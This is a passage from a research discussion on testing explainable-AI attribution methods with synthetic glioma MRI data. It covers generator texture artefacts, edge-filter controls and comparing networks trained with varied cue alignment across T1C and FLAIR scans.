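The generator may also leave faint patterns in synthetic images, such as the lattice that Kim and colleagues saw in their early results. These patterns are harmless if they are the same in both classes. But if round and irregular tumours come from different procedures, their textures may differ and give the network a second, unplanned cue. If the texture difference is on T1C, the attribution map would highlight the same tumour whichever cue the network used, so its use of the unplanned cue would go unnoticed. If the difference is on T1 or T2 and the network uses it, a faithful map would appear to be wrong.

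Researchers could look for such traces by cutting a small, fixed-size disc from the centre of each tumour, where the outer edge isn't visible, and training a classifier on the discs from one modality at a time. Accuracy above 50% would mean that something other than the outline separates the classes. Making both classes with the same procedure would make such traces less likely.

Oliveira and colleagues multiplied the brightness of a real slice by a lesion pattern instead of using a generator, which could have left traces in the image. But they point out that this method can create suppressors, because the tissue around a lesion helps a network infer what lies beneath it.

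A cue can also be too easy to attribute. In the task with moving shapes, the shapes had to be strong for the XAI-TRIS networks to reach the required accuracy, and Clark and colleagues warn that these shapes stand out more than objects in real images usually do. Edge filters did well on this task, but they fail on example lesion slices from Gjølbye and colleagues because the lesions lack clear edges. Gliomas often fade into the surrounding brain, so a ranking based on sharply painted tumours may favour methods that respond to edges. The synthetic ranking already failed to match the removal test on real scans. Repeating the test at several contrast levels, with an edge filter as a control at each, would show how far the ranking depends on the sharpness of the tumours.

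An artificial test can also be unfairly hard. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark unlike real conditions could lead people to reject a useful method. Haufe and colleagues consider benchmarks a partial form of validation, most useful for finding cases where a method fails.

### Comparing networks instead of pixels

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training several networks that rely on the modalities to different degrees. Clark and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy could produce very different maps. For each setting, Oliveira and colleagues trained 15 networks from different random starting points and kept the three most accurate. With the synthetic gliomas, researchers can vary what a network learns more directly by changing the alignment probabilities.

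The table gives three possible settings. The last column again weights each cue by its log-odds, assuming that the errors on T1C and FLAIR are independent and that the network can detect both shapes clearly.

| Alignment on T1C | Alignment on FLAIR | FLAIR's share of the best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 28% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 70% | 90% | 72% |

In the middle row the cues are equally informative, so the dataset doesn't favour either scan. No cue is perfect, so the shapes conflict in 18% to 34% of the training images, and conflicting shapes in an edited image would not be new to the network.

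Researchers would then show all the networks the same test images and compare how much attribution each scan receives. An edge filter would give the same map for every network because it depends only on the image. A faithful method should assign more attribution to FLAIR for networks that rely on it more. This comparison doesn't require an exact pixel-level target, but it also can't show whether the attribution is in the right place within a scan.

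The weights in the table are only predictions. A network may favour T1C because the tumour is easier to see there, or use a cue that nobody planted. For each trained network, researchers would still have to edit the shape on one scan at a time, measure how much the network's score changes, and use that measurement as the reference for the attribution map.
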